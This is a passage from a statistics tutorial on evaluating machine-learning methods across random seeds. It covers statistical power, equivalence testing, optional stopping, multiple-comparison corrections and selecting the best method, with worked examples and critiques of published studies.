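For conclusions about the fixed test set, the correlation between trials is at most this share, m/N. The limit follows from an inequality Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1948, and it holds for any learning method. If every training example raised or lowered the result by its own fixed amount, the correlation would be exactly m/N. If the result depends on combinations of examples, the correlation is lower, because a whole combination is less likely to recur than a single example. Random initial weights lower it further. Replacing ρ with m/N in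 the formula therefore gives a cautious version of the test, shown here for the ten differences in the invented example.

| Size of the pool | Highest possible correlation | t at that correlation | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the training sample | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 5 times | 0.20 | 2.26 | 0.025 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 2.91 | 0.009 |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 4.03 | 0.0015 |

The ordinary paired test is accurate enough when the pool is 100 times the size of the training sample. If the pool is only twice the size of the sample, A's lead over ten trials could be well short of significance.

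The standard error can again be too small by a larger factor when there are more trials. Shimada and colleagues, whose table appeared earlier, draw 50 training samples from each dataset. If a training sample took up a tenth of its pool, the standard error over 50 trials could be too small by a factor of up to 2.6, compared with 1.5 for ten trials. If each trial also draws new test examples from the pool, overlap between the test sets adds further correlation, which this limit does not cover. Authors who subsample can help readers by reporting the pool size next to the training sample size.

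## How large a difference ten trials can detect

The power of a test depends on the size of the true difference, the spread between trials, the number of trials and the significance level. The calculations below assume independent, normally distributed results, so they are too optimistic for trials that share data.

### The power of ten trials

With ten trials, the mean paired difference must exceed 1.833 standard errors to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true difference is that size, the test will miss it about half the time, because the observed mean is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For 80% power, a common target, the true difference must be about 2.7 standard errors, or about 0.85 standard deviations of the paired differences. In the invented example, that is about 0.3 points.

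If the runs of A and B are unrelated, the true difference would have to be about 1.15 standard deviations of accuracy for ten trials to detect it. The two methods have a typical standard deviation of 0.87 points, so this is about 1.0 point. The table gives the power of ten trials for several true differences, assuming the standard deviations in the example are the true ones.

| True lead of A, in points | Power, paired test | Power, unrelated runs |
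|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 34% |
| 1.0 | over 99% | 79% |

### How many trials smaller differences need

For a one-sided paired test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of trials is approximately

n ≈ 6.18 × (s/d)² + 1.4

where d is the true difference and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For unrelated runs, s is the standard deviation of accuracy, and each method needs about

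n ≈ 12.37 × (s/d)² + 0.7

The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². On a normal curve, 1.645 standard errors cuts off the top 5%, and the true difference must lie another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of results to pass it. The unrelated runs need twice as much because each method contributes its own variance. The small added terms allow for estimating s. For 90% power, 8.56 replaces 6.18.

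| True difference, in points | Paired trials | Unrelated trials of each method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 106 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 237 |
| 0.1 | 88 | about 940 |
| 0.05 | about 350 | about 3,800 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares a neural network with memory to one without, gives an example for a paired two-sided test with 80% power. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points in the share of runs that learned the task at all would take 93 seeds, and a gap of 5 points would take 369. The study's pilot had three seeds, which could have supported only a gap of about 20 points or more. Using a yes-or-no outcome increases the number of seeds needed here because it ignores how well each run did.

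The formula requires a value for s before the main experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends estimating it from a pilot of about ten seeds and setting d to the smallest improvement the researchers would care about. This is sensible, but ten seeds give only a rough estimate of s. If the ten trials of A and B were the pilot, the formula would give 23 paired trials to detect a difference of 0.2 points, but the values of s in its 95% confidence interval would give anywhere from 12 to 74.

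Smaller pilots are much worse. In one example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, an experiment needs 17 runs of each algorithm, but a five-run pilot that happens to underestimate the standard deviation by 40% would suggest seven. With seven runs, the true power is a little under 50%. The paper recommends at least 20 runs in the pilot and then more runs in the experiment than the formula prescribes. In the experiments in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, planners were much less likely to run too few trials if they used the upper end of a confidence interval for the pilot's variance.

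### Five seeds in reinforcement learning

*How Many Random Seeds?* was published in 2018, when papers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, commonly used five seeds or fewer. It opens with a comparison of two "algorithms" that are actually the same program, which controls a simulated running robot. With five seeds each, Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, a Type I error because there was no real difference to detect.

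One such error could be chance, so the paper also estimated how common they were. It repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. Welch's test erred slightly more than 5% of the time with small groups, and a bootstrap interval erred about 10% of the time with groups of five.

*How Many Random Seeds?* illustrates statistical power with two versions of an algorithm that differ in design. Over five seeds, they scored 3,523 and 4,905 on average, with a two-sided p-value of 0.1. If the true gap equaled the observed one, the test would have a 51% chance of missing it with five seeds and a 19% chance with ten. With ten seeds, the p-value was 0.0037.

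The 51% power figure restates the p-value, because the observed gap fell almost exactly on the one-sided test's threshold and a true difference at the threshold always gives power of about 50%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) advises against calculating power from the observed outcome of a single experiment for this sort of reason. Researchers can avoid the problem by basing the calculation on the smallest difference that would matter to them.

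### Why significant results from weak tests are exaggerated

When power is low, only unusually large observed differences reach significance. Suppose A's true lead is one standard error. By the normal approximation, the observed lead is significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which happens 26% of the time. The significant observed leads average 2.25 standard errors, more than twice the true lead.

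| True difference, in standard errors | Power | Average significant estimate, as a multiple of the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 26% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 1.1 |

If the runs are unrelated, the standard error in the invented example is 0.39 points. If A's true lead were also 0.39 points and researchers published only significant results, the average published lead would be about 0.88 points. A larger follow-up would typically find less than half the published lead, even if everyone had worked carefully.

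Some significant results will also favor the worse method, because the boldface rule allows either method to win. With a true difference of half a standard error, the better method comes out significantly ahead about 12.6% of the time and the worse one about 1.6% of the time, so about one significant result in nine has the wrong sign.

Card and colleagues looked for weak tests in language research. They collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. For each task, they estimated the smallest difference between two models that a test at the 5% level would detect with 80% power. On three of the tasks, the average claimed improvement was well below this:

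| Task | Test examples | Smallest detectable difference, in points | Average claimed improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |

Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test data. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. In machine translation, they estimated that a test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, the standard automatic score at the time.

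These calculations are for pairs of fixed, trained models, so the relevant sample size is the number of test examples. They leave out variation from retraining.

Simulation can also estimate a test's power for repeated trials. Researchers choose a true difference and a spread, simulate thousands of experiments, apply the planned test to each and count how many give a significant result in the right direction. This takes a few minutes on a laptop and can include features missing from the formulas, such as occasional failed runs.

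### Thresholds for comparing single runs

Many comparisons use a single run of each method. Given the spreads in the example, single unrelated runs of A and B would have to differ by about 2.6 points for the difference to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calculated thresholds of this kind for sparse autoencoders, tools that break a language model's internal activity into separate features. He evaluated the same trained autoencoder five times with different seeds, so all the spread came from the evaluation itself. If s is the standard deviation over these five evaluations, two single scores must differ by

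2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

to be significant. The 2.776 is the two-sided t threshold with 4 degrees of freedom, and the √2 is there because both scores vary.

The thresholds differ greatly between benchmarks. One benchmark, which tests whether a few features can identify a concept, had a mean accuracy of 0.800 and a threshold of 0.008 when averaged over 113 datasets. Another, which measures how selectively one can disable a concept, had a mean score of 0.094 and a threshold of 0.083 at one setting. At that setting, an autoencoder would have to score almost twice as high as a rival with the mean score for a single comparison to be meaningful.

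Chanin also gives thresholds for averages over several seeds, but these are too low. His formula gives 2.27s for three seeds and 1.46s for five, but his text gives about 1.6s and about 1.0s, which match the formula without its factor of √2.

The name "minimum reliable difference" also overstates these thresholds a little. They limit false findings, but a true difference exactly at the threshold would be detected only about half the time. They also exclude variation from retraining the autoencoder. When Chanin trained four similar variants with three seeds each, a different variant scored best with each seed on several benchmarks.

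In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) measured how often the best-scoring method changes from one small experiment to another. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. Researchers often test it by leaving some classes of a dataset out of training and averaging the results over at most five random choices of which classes to leave out.

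Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 such trials for each of five detection methods on several image datasets. They then drew five results per method from this pool 10,000 times, each time noting which method had the highest average. Three methods each had a substantial chance of ranking first. On one dataset and measure, all five, including the simple baseline, had a chance above 15%.

They also used Welch's test to find how many trials each pair of methods needed before their scores differed significantly. Five or fewer trials were enough for only six pairs, and for several pairs even 1,000 were not enough. With 1,000 trials of each method, a two-sided test has 80% power to detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Any true difference between the methods in those pairs is therefore probably small compared with the variation between trials, and few users would notice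 it.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "comparable"

A nonsignificant result suggests that a difference is small after a thousand trials, but it may be very weak evidence of that after ten. For unrelated runs of A and B, the p-value is about 0.11, so both methods appear in bold. However, the 90% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.18 to 1.18 points. B could be slightly better, or A could be more than a point better, so the data don't show that the methods perform about equally well.

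The boldface rule makes this problem worse because more methods end up in bold when an experiment is weak. If A's true lead is half a point and the runs are unrelated, B will be in bold about 66% of the time with ten trials and about 85% of the time with three. A researcher who wants to describe a new method as "on par with the state of the art" therefore has a better chance of doing so with fewer trials.

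A confidence interval for the difference would fix much of this, because it shows the smallest and largest advantages consistent with the data.

### Testing for equivalence

To show that two methods perform about equally well, researchers need a test whose null hypothesis is that they differ by a meaningful amount. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests or TOST, works as follows:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin M, the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
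2. Test the null hypothesis that A is worse than B by M or more.
3. Test the null hypothesis that A is better than B by M or more.
4. Declare the methods equivalent within M if both tests reject at the 5% level.

The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so at most one of the rejections can be an error, and the overall Type I error rate stays at 5%. The procedure is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −M and M. The level is 90% because each test puts 5% in one tail.

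For the paired data, the interval is 0.5 ± 1.833 × 0.118, or 0.28 to 0.72 points. The methods are therefore equivalent within 1 point, but the interval does not show equivalence within 0.5 because its upper end is above that margin. A is also significantly better than B, which is consistent with equivalence within 1 point because the advantage is smaller than that. With unrelated runs, the interval is −0.18 to 1.18 points, which establishes neither a difference nor equivalence within 1 point.

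The result means little if researchers pick the margin after seeing the data, because any dataset shows equivalence within a wide enough margin. Here, any margin above 0.72 would be enough. The right margin depends on the use. Half a point might be trivial for sorting holiday photographs but important for a medical screening program. Bayesian regions of practical equivalence require the same choice.

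Showing equivalence also takes more trials than detecting a difference of the same size. Even if the two methods are exactly equal, 80% power requires roughly 8.6 × (s/M)² paired trials, plus one or two. In the invented example, showing equivalence within 0.2 points would take about 32 trials, while detecting a lead of 0.2 points would take 23.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* was prompted by an inconclusive test in an earlier study by one of its authors. That study compared two training methods with two runs each. Their mean AUC scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.006 of each other, but the test did not establish equivalence within 0.01 (p = 0.33).

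In the later analysis, simulations of the experiment with two identical methods established equivalence only about 3% of the time. At the observed spread of 0.008, a 90% interval from two runs per method typically extends about 0.023 either side of the difference, more than twice the equivalence margin. The experiment would have needed 12 runs of each method for 80% power. That figure is uncertain because the spread was estimated from so few runs, and allowing for this gives a 95% interval of 4 to 3,542 runs.

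### Practical importance and the probability of outperforming

With enough trials, a tiny difference can be highly significant. A lead of 0.05 points over 1,000 paired trials, with the same spread as in the example, gives the same t of 4.23 as a lead of half a point over ten. A lead of 0.05 points is one extra correct answer in 2,000. The p-value doesn't show whether that gain matters, which depends on the application and on what the new method costs to run.

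Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging a method by the probability that it beats another in a random run, which they write P(A > B). They estimate this from the share of paired trials that A wins and compute a 95% bootstrap interval by resampling the pairs. They recommend declaring A better if the result is both

- statistically significant, meaning that the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, and
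- statistically meaningful, meaning that the upper end is above 0.75.

A wins nine of the ten trials in the example, so the estimate is 0.9. The interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.0, and A passes both conditions.

This probability is easier to explain to a user than a t-statistic, but it depends on how one pairs the runs. If A and B used unrelated samples and seeds, A would win only about 66% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The 90% figure applies when a user trains both methods on the same data, and the 66% figure when a user compares results from two separate laboratories.

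Whether a lead meets the 0.75 threshold also depends on its size relative to random variation, not on whether it is large enough to matter in practice. If the differences are normally distributed, P(A > B) is 0.75 when the lead is 0.67 times the standard deviation of the differences, which is 0.25 points for the paired trials and 0.83 points for unrelated runs. If two methods hardly varied between runs, a lead of 0.01 points could give a probability close to 1.

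The condition for a "meaningful" result is also fairly weak, because it requires only that the data don't rule out a probability above 0.75. A would pass with 20 wins in 29 trials, or 69%. Researchers who want evidence that the probability exceeds 0.75 should require the lower end of the interval to be above 0.75.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 trials, based on a formula for 5% false positives and 5% false negatives when the true probability of winning is 0.75. That formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two unpaired groups. Their procedure counts wins in pairs, which uses less of the information in the data. With 29 pairs, a method needs at least 20 wins to pass, and one that truly wins 75% of the time passes in about 83% of experiments, not the intended 95%. Reaching 95% takes roughly 40 pairs.

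They used simulations based on their five tasks to compare their criterion with common practice. The rates below are approximate, and a miss is a failure to detect a difference large enough to count as meaningful.

| Rule for declaring A better | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method, with a minimum lead | 10% | 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, with the same minimum lead | under 5% | 90% |
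| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | 5% | 30% |

The minimum lead was set at about two standard deviations of a single run, to match typical published improvements. With 50 runs, the average is precise enough to detect much smaller differences, so most of those misses come from the high threshold. Bouthillier and colleagues also say this, and note that a t-test avoids the problem because its threshold depends on the variance and the number of runs. The simulations are therefore a good argument against fixed thresholds, but they do not show that the probability of outperforming is a better criterion than a t-test.

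### Adding trials after looking at the results

Researchers who get a p-value of 0.11 after ten trials may want to run ten more. If they would have stopped after a significant result, the extra trials give them a second chance to find a difference.

If two methods are equally good, a one-sided 5% test run after ten trials and again after 20 has about an 8% chance of being significant at least once. The chance is less than 10% because the second test reuses the first ten trials. Testing after every ten trials, up to 50, raises the chance to about 13%. Researchers who keep adding trials and retesting without limit will eventually get p < 0.05, even for identical methods. Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the estimated difference, because researchers stop when chance favors one method.

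The trial counts that Kirchheim and colleagues report have this weakness, because they record when each comparison first became significant. If two classifiers are equally accurate, a two-sided 5% test repeated at 20 equally spaced checks will find a significant difference about 25% of the time, and their procedure allowed many more checks. Some of the differences that seemed to need only a few trials may therefore have been due to chance. The results for pairs that never reached significance are more convincing, because those pairs had so many opportunities to reach it.

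The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials in advance. Researchers who want the option of stopping early can plan for it by using a stricter significance level. For two equally spaced looks at the data, testing at about 3% each time keeps the overall one-sided error rate at 5%.

Another option is to run a separate replication, as Nugent and Deng (2026) did in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*. They train image models on computer-generated scenes chosen to be difficult, and compare the largest error that a search can find for each trained model. When the task was estimating surface angles, their method's worst error averaged 27° over five seeds, compared with 37° to 51° for four baselines. Three of the four differences were not significant (p-values from 0.056 to 0.15). One of the five runs went badly, with a worst error of 44°.

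Nugent and Deng then ran a replication with 15 seeds and reported it alongside the original. The average was again 27°, two of the 15 runs had errors above 40°, and the largest of the four p-values was 0.002. They estimated that the original test, with five seeds, had a power of about 0.3. Because they reported both attempts, readers can account for the second by doubling the p-value. Doubling 0.002 gives 0.004, which is still strong evidence, but a replication p-value of 0.04 would have become 0.08, which is not.

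## Comparing several methods on one dataset

Most accuracy tables compare more than two methods. Suppose a paper tests a new method against five baselines at the 5% level, and the new method is no better than any of them. If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one Type I error would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The probability of at least one Type I error in a stated set of tests is called the family-wise error rate.

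Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, warned machine-learning researchers that running many t-tests can produce significant results by chance. He describes a study that used 154 t-tests at the 5% level to compare fourteen variations on several algorithms with a default classifier on eleven datasets. If no real differences existed, an average of 154 × 0.05 = 7.7 tests would still be significant. With independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result would be 99.96%, and reducing it to 5% would require a significance level of about 0.0003 for each test.

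### Dunnett's procedure for tests that share a method

The five tests in the first example are not independent, because the new method's mean appears in all of them. If lucky trials raise that mean by 0.3 points, the method's lead over every baseline grows by 0.3 points.

Suppose every method has n unrelated trials and the same variance σ². The lead over one baseline then has variance 2σ²/n. Two such leads share the variance of the new method's mean, σ²/n, so their correlation is 0.5. For unequal numbers of trials, the software documentation page *dunnettTest function* gives the correlation between the leads over baselines i and j as

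√( nᵢnⱼ / ((nᵢ + n₀)(nⱼ + n₀)) )

where n₀ is the number of trials of the shared method.

Because of this correlation, false findings tend to occur together. The average number is still 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 per experiment, but the chance of at least one falls from 23% to about 17%.

*A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* (Dunnett, 1955) introduced the standard test for this design. The test uses one threshold for all five t-statistics, chosen so that the largest exceeds it only 5% of the time when there are no real differences. With ten trials of each of six methods and one variance estimated from all 60 runs, the threshold is about 2.29. It would be 1.67 for a single test, and 2.40 if each baseline were tested at the 1% level, which ignores the correlation between the t-statistics.

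The procedure also gives a lower confidence bound for each lead, and all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence. *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths* (Finner, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applies it to an Alzheimer's trial that compared four treatments with a placebo. One dose did better than the placebo by 3.710 points on a symptom scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0496. Its lower bound was 0.006 points, so the trial barely established any benefit, which readers could not have learned from the p-value alone.

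Running the new method more often than the baselines is worthwhile because it takes part in every comparison. With five baselines and 60 trials in total, running the new method 20 times and each baseline eight times makes the standard error of its lead over each baseline 6% smaller than running every method ten times.

Dunnett's threshold assumes unrelated runs. For paired trials, researchers can adapt the sign-flip test by flipping the signs of all five differences from a trial together. They record the largest of the five t-statistics for each of the 1,024 sign patterns and use the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed as the threshold. Flipping the differences together preserves any correlation among them, but like the ordinary sign-flip test, this method assumes the differences are symmetric.

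### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Other corrections use only the p-values, so they work with any valid test. Suppose the five comparisons give one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Without correction, the first four are significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each p-value must be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01, and only the first p-value meets this threshold. The probabilities of the five possible errors then add up to at most 5%, however the tests are correlated. Salzberg uses the name for a slightly different formula, which assumes the tests are independent and is now usually called the Šidák correction. In practice the two give nearly identical levels, such as 0.000325 and 0.000333 for 154 tests.

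Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold as it goes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject only the null hypotheses before it.

To see why this is safe, suppose that three of the five null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these three, it has rejected at most two others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three p-values is that small is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5%. The same argument works for any number of true null hypotheses and doesn't require the p-values to be independent. Holm's procedure rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity.

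The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1 × 0.05/5, the next with 2 × 0.05/5, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and reject its null hypothesis and all those before it, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

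| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Differences declared** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

The right choice depends on what the authors want to claim.

- **"The new method beats this baseline."** If the authors chose the baseline in advance and the claim concerns only that one, an uncorrected test is enough.
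- **"The new method beats each baseline on this list."** Bonferroni, Holm and Dunnett limit the chance that the list contains any error to 5%.
- **"Most of the differences on this list are real."** Benjamini–Hochberg protects this weaker claim. Its guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, which one-sided tests against a shared method typically have.
- **"The new method beats all five baselines."** This needs no correction, provided all five tests are significant at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one null hypothesis is true, and the test of that hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of being significant. Here the p-value of 0.200 rules the claim out.

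The false discovery rate is not very reassuring for a short list of findings. If researchers declared four differences in every experiment, a rate of 5% would allow an average of one false finding every five experiments. The rate is more useful for screening dozens of variants when researchers will retest the promising ones. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, applies Benjamini–Hochberg to every family of comparisons and reports both raw and corrected p-values, so readers can apply a different correction.

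### Which tests to correct for

The main argument against correction is that it reduces power. If ten paired trials have an 80% chance of detecting a lead in a single test at the 5% level, they have only about a 50% chance at the 1% level that Bonferroni requires for five tests. Correction also seems to put thorough comparisons at a disadvantage, because each added baseline makes it harder to show a difference from the others. Authors could make their results look stronger by leaving baselines out.

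The same measured difference between two methods is weaker evidence when it stands out among 30 comparisons than when it comes from a single planned test, because the largest of 30 results is often large by chance. University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* begins with a similar problem, from chemistry students who had compared 20 to 30 compounds with one control.

A more radical objection is that no two methods have exactly equal accuracy, so rejecting exact equality is never a false finding. Finner and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who called it "foolish" to ask whether two effects differ. But researchers can still get the direction wrong, which is an error in a one-sided test.

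*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines a family as "a set of tests among which one could have chosen a winner", so it applies no multiple-testing correction to one primary comparison fixed in advance. This is sensible if readers can verify that the comparison was fixed in advance. If the abstract would have mentioned whichever of the five baselines the new method happened to beat, all five tests belong in the family.

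Two studies from late 2026 use Holm's procedure within declared families of tests. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) tests seven trained vision models in four comparisons each, and treats these 28 tests as the primary family and a further 21 as a separate one. To be significant, the smallest p-value in the primary family must therefore be at most 0.05/28, or 0.0018. If all 49 tests were in one family, it would have to be at most 0.0010.

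*CÆNL* (2026), a study of choosing the most useful examples to label for training, retrains its classifiers under paired seeds. Its original experiments used six seeds and made seven comparisons for each accuracy measure. With six seeds, the smallest possible two-sided sign-flip p-value is 0.031, which is above the first Holm threshold for even two comparisons (0.025), so the corrected test could never find a significant difference. A later set of comparisons uses ten seeds, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.002, small enough for a family of up to 25 tests. Those comparisons and the sample size were fixed before the runs. The paper also states that correcting within families gives no single guarantee for the whole research program, because some follow-ups were designed after earlier results were known.

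Whether a result is significant can depend on which tests are corrected together as a family. *EnvOS* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that operate computers, discusses two comparisons in which one side won all eight of the pairs that differed, each with a p-value of 0.0078. Each is significant on its own, but in a paper-wide family of 12 tests the first Holm threshold is 0.0042, so neither could pass at that step. If six other tests had smaller p-values and passed first, the threshold would rise to 0.0083 and both would pass. *EnvOS* labels any result that is significant in its own part of the study but not across the whole paper.

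Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers power, so a nonsignificant result becomes even weaker evidence that two methods perform equally well. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) calculates the power of each test at the Holm threshold and draws a conclusion only where power is at least 80%. For the other tests, it reports only the estimate and its interval. Researchers could do the same for most accuracy tables without extra training runs.

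### Problems with the boldface rule

The boldface rule compares every method in a row with the one that has the highest mean, usually without correction. The highest mean is partly due to luck. Suppose six methods have the same true accuracy and each mean has a standard error of 0.25 points. On average, the highest mean will be 0.32 points above the true accuracy, and the usual 95% confidence interval around it will contain the true accuracy only about 86% of the time. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) explains that choosing a result for its size changes the coverage of ordinary intervals.

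The test then compares every other method with this inflated mean. If the runs are independent and the standard errors are known, each of the six equally good methods has a 17% chance of not being bolded. The chance that at least one of them is not bolded is about 57%, although the caption gives 5%. With two methods, the two chances are 5% and 10%.

Readers can also misread the bold type as dividing the methods into two groups. For example, if three methods have means of 84.8, 84.4 and 84.0, each with a standard error of 0.25 over ten unrelated trials, the standard error of the difference between any two is 0.354.

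| Comparison | Difference | t | Significant (t above 1.73)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.4 | 1.13 | No |
| Second and third | 0.4 | 1.13 | No |
| First and third | 0.8 | 2.26 | Yes |

The first two methods are in bold and the third is not. The data separate the second method from the third no better than they separate the first from the second, so the bolding is not evidence that the second is better than the third. Because "not significantly worse" is not transitive, sorting methods into groups of equals would require equivalence tests instead.

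Noisy methods are harder to exclude from the bold entries. Suppose a fourth method has a mean of 83.5 and a standard error of 0.75. It is 1.3 points below the best method, but the standard error of that difference is 0.79, so t is only 1.64, below the threshold of about 1.80 for Welch's test. This method is therefore in bold at 83.5, while the more consistent one at 84.0 is not. If the best method is noisy, all the others become harder to exclude. With a standard error of 0.75 for the best method and 0.25 for the others, any method within about 1.4 points of the best would be in bold.

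### Gupta's subset selection

Statisticians have studied how to identify the best of several candidates since the 1950s. Shanti Gupta's rule is very close to the boldface rule. For methods with n unrelated trials each and a common standard deviation s, it keeps every method whose mean is at least

highest mean − d × s × √(2/n)

Here d is the one-sided Dunnett threshold for comparing one method with all the others. The selected set contains the truly best method with at least 95% probability.

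Dunnett's threshold accounts for choosing the reference after seeing the results. The best method stays in the set only if it does not fall too far behind any of its five rivals, whichever of them comes out on top. This is the same event as having no false finding in five tests that share a method. The six tests, one for each method, need no further correction because, as Finner and colleagues explain, only one method can be the single best, so at most one of the six null hypotheses is true.

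Suppose we compare method A with B and four other hypothetical baselines, running ten independent trials of each, and every mean has a standard error of 0.25 points. With d = 2.29, Gupta's rule keeps every method whose mean is within 0.81 points of the highest. The ordinary boldface rule keeps only those within 0.61 points.

| Method | Mean | Bold? | In Gupta's set? | 95% interval for lead over the best of the others |
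|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.8 | Yes | Yes | −0.31 to 1.31 |
| B | 84.3 | Yes | Yes | −1.31 to 0.31 |
| C | 84.1 | No | Yes | −1.51 to 0.11 |
| D | 83.8 | No | No | −1.81 to 0 |
| E | 83.4 | No | No | −2.21 to 0 |
| F | 82.6 | No | No | −3.01 to 0 |

The boldface rule excludes C, which could still be the best. A paper could fix this by using the larger threshold and saying in the caption that bold marks every method that could still be the best, with 95% confidence.

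If the trials are paired and every two methods are about equally correlated, researchers can first subtract each trial's average accuracy from its six results. The same rule then applies with a smaller standard deviation and slightly fewer degrees of freedom. For unequal spreads, *Adaptive Multiple Comparisons With the Best*, by Chen, Brannath and Futschik, gives a version that uses each method's own variance and Welch's approximation. Noisy methods remain hard to exclude, which is appropriate for a set of possible winners because a noisy mean is weaker evidence that a method is not the best. This is a problem only if readers take membership in the set as a sign of quality.

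The rule tends to keep too many methods because its threshold has to work even if all six are equally good, which makes it stricter than necessary when several are clearly worse. Chen and colleagues propose estimating how many candidates are in contention and using a threshold for that number. Their estimate depends on having many candidates, as in their examples of wheat varieties and positions in a genome, so it would probably not help much with six methods.

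### Hsu's multiple comparisons with the best

*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"* (Hsu, 1981) moved from listing candidates for the best method to giving confidence bounds on how far each one is from the best. *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best* (Hsu, 1984) then developed two-sided intervals for the difference between each method's true accuracy and that of its best rival. A positive difference means that the method is the best.

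The last column of the table above shows these intervals. Each one is the method's mean minus the highest mean among the others, plus or minus the 0.81 from Gupta's rule. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, we extend it to reach zero. For A, the difference is 0.5, which gives −0.31 to 1.31. For D, the difference is −1.0, which gives −1.81 to −0.19, so the upper limit becomes 0. All six intervals are correct at once with at least 95% probability.

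An upper limit of zero means that the method is not the best, so the upper limits reproduce Gupta's set. The lower limits show how much accuracy a user could lose by picking a given method, which neither Gupta's set nor bold type shows. A's lower limit is −0.31, so a user who picks A loses at most 0.31 points compared with the best of the others. That may be enough for someone who just needs to choose a method, even though the data do not prove that A is the best.

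The lower limits also correspond to an older design by Robert Bechhofer. Researchers choose a difference small enough to ignore, then run enough trials to have a 95% probability that the method with the highest mean is the best one, provided the best method's true lead is larger than that difference. With six methods, a known standard deviation of 0.79 points and an ignorable difference of 0.3 points, this takes 70 trials of each method.

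### The model confidence set

Gupta's guarantee applies to each best method separately. If all six methods were equally good, each would have at least a 95% chance of being in the set, but all six would be in it together only about 78% of the time. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, call a guarantee for each best method pointwise coverage and a guarantee for all of them together uniform coverage.

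Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, aim for uniform coverage. Their procedure, which comes from economic forecasting, works by elimination:

1. Test whether all remaining methods are equally good.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the worst-performing method and return to step 1.
3. If it does not, stop and keep all the remaining methods.

For large samples, the final set has at least a 95% probability of containing every method tied for best. Errors don't accumulate over the repeated tests, because the procedure stops at the first test that fails to reject equality. With enough data, it removes all the inferior methods before it removes any of the best ones. It can then lose a best method only by wrongly rejecting equality among the best methods, which happens at most 5% of the time.

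Hansen and colleagues estimate the thresholds by bootstrap, which allows for correlation between methods. For the normally distributed example, one can instead take the thresholds from the distribution of the studentized range, which is the gap between the highest and lowest sample means of several equally good methods, divided by the estimated standard error of a mean.

| Methods left | Gap between highest and lowest | Gap needed to reject equality | Result |
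|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 2.2 | 1.04 | Remove F |
| A to E | 1.4 | 1.00 | Remove E |
| A to D | 1.0 | 0.94 | Remove D |
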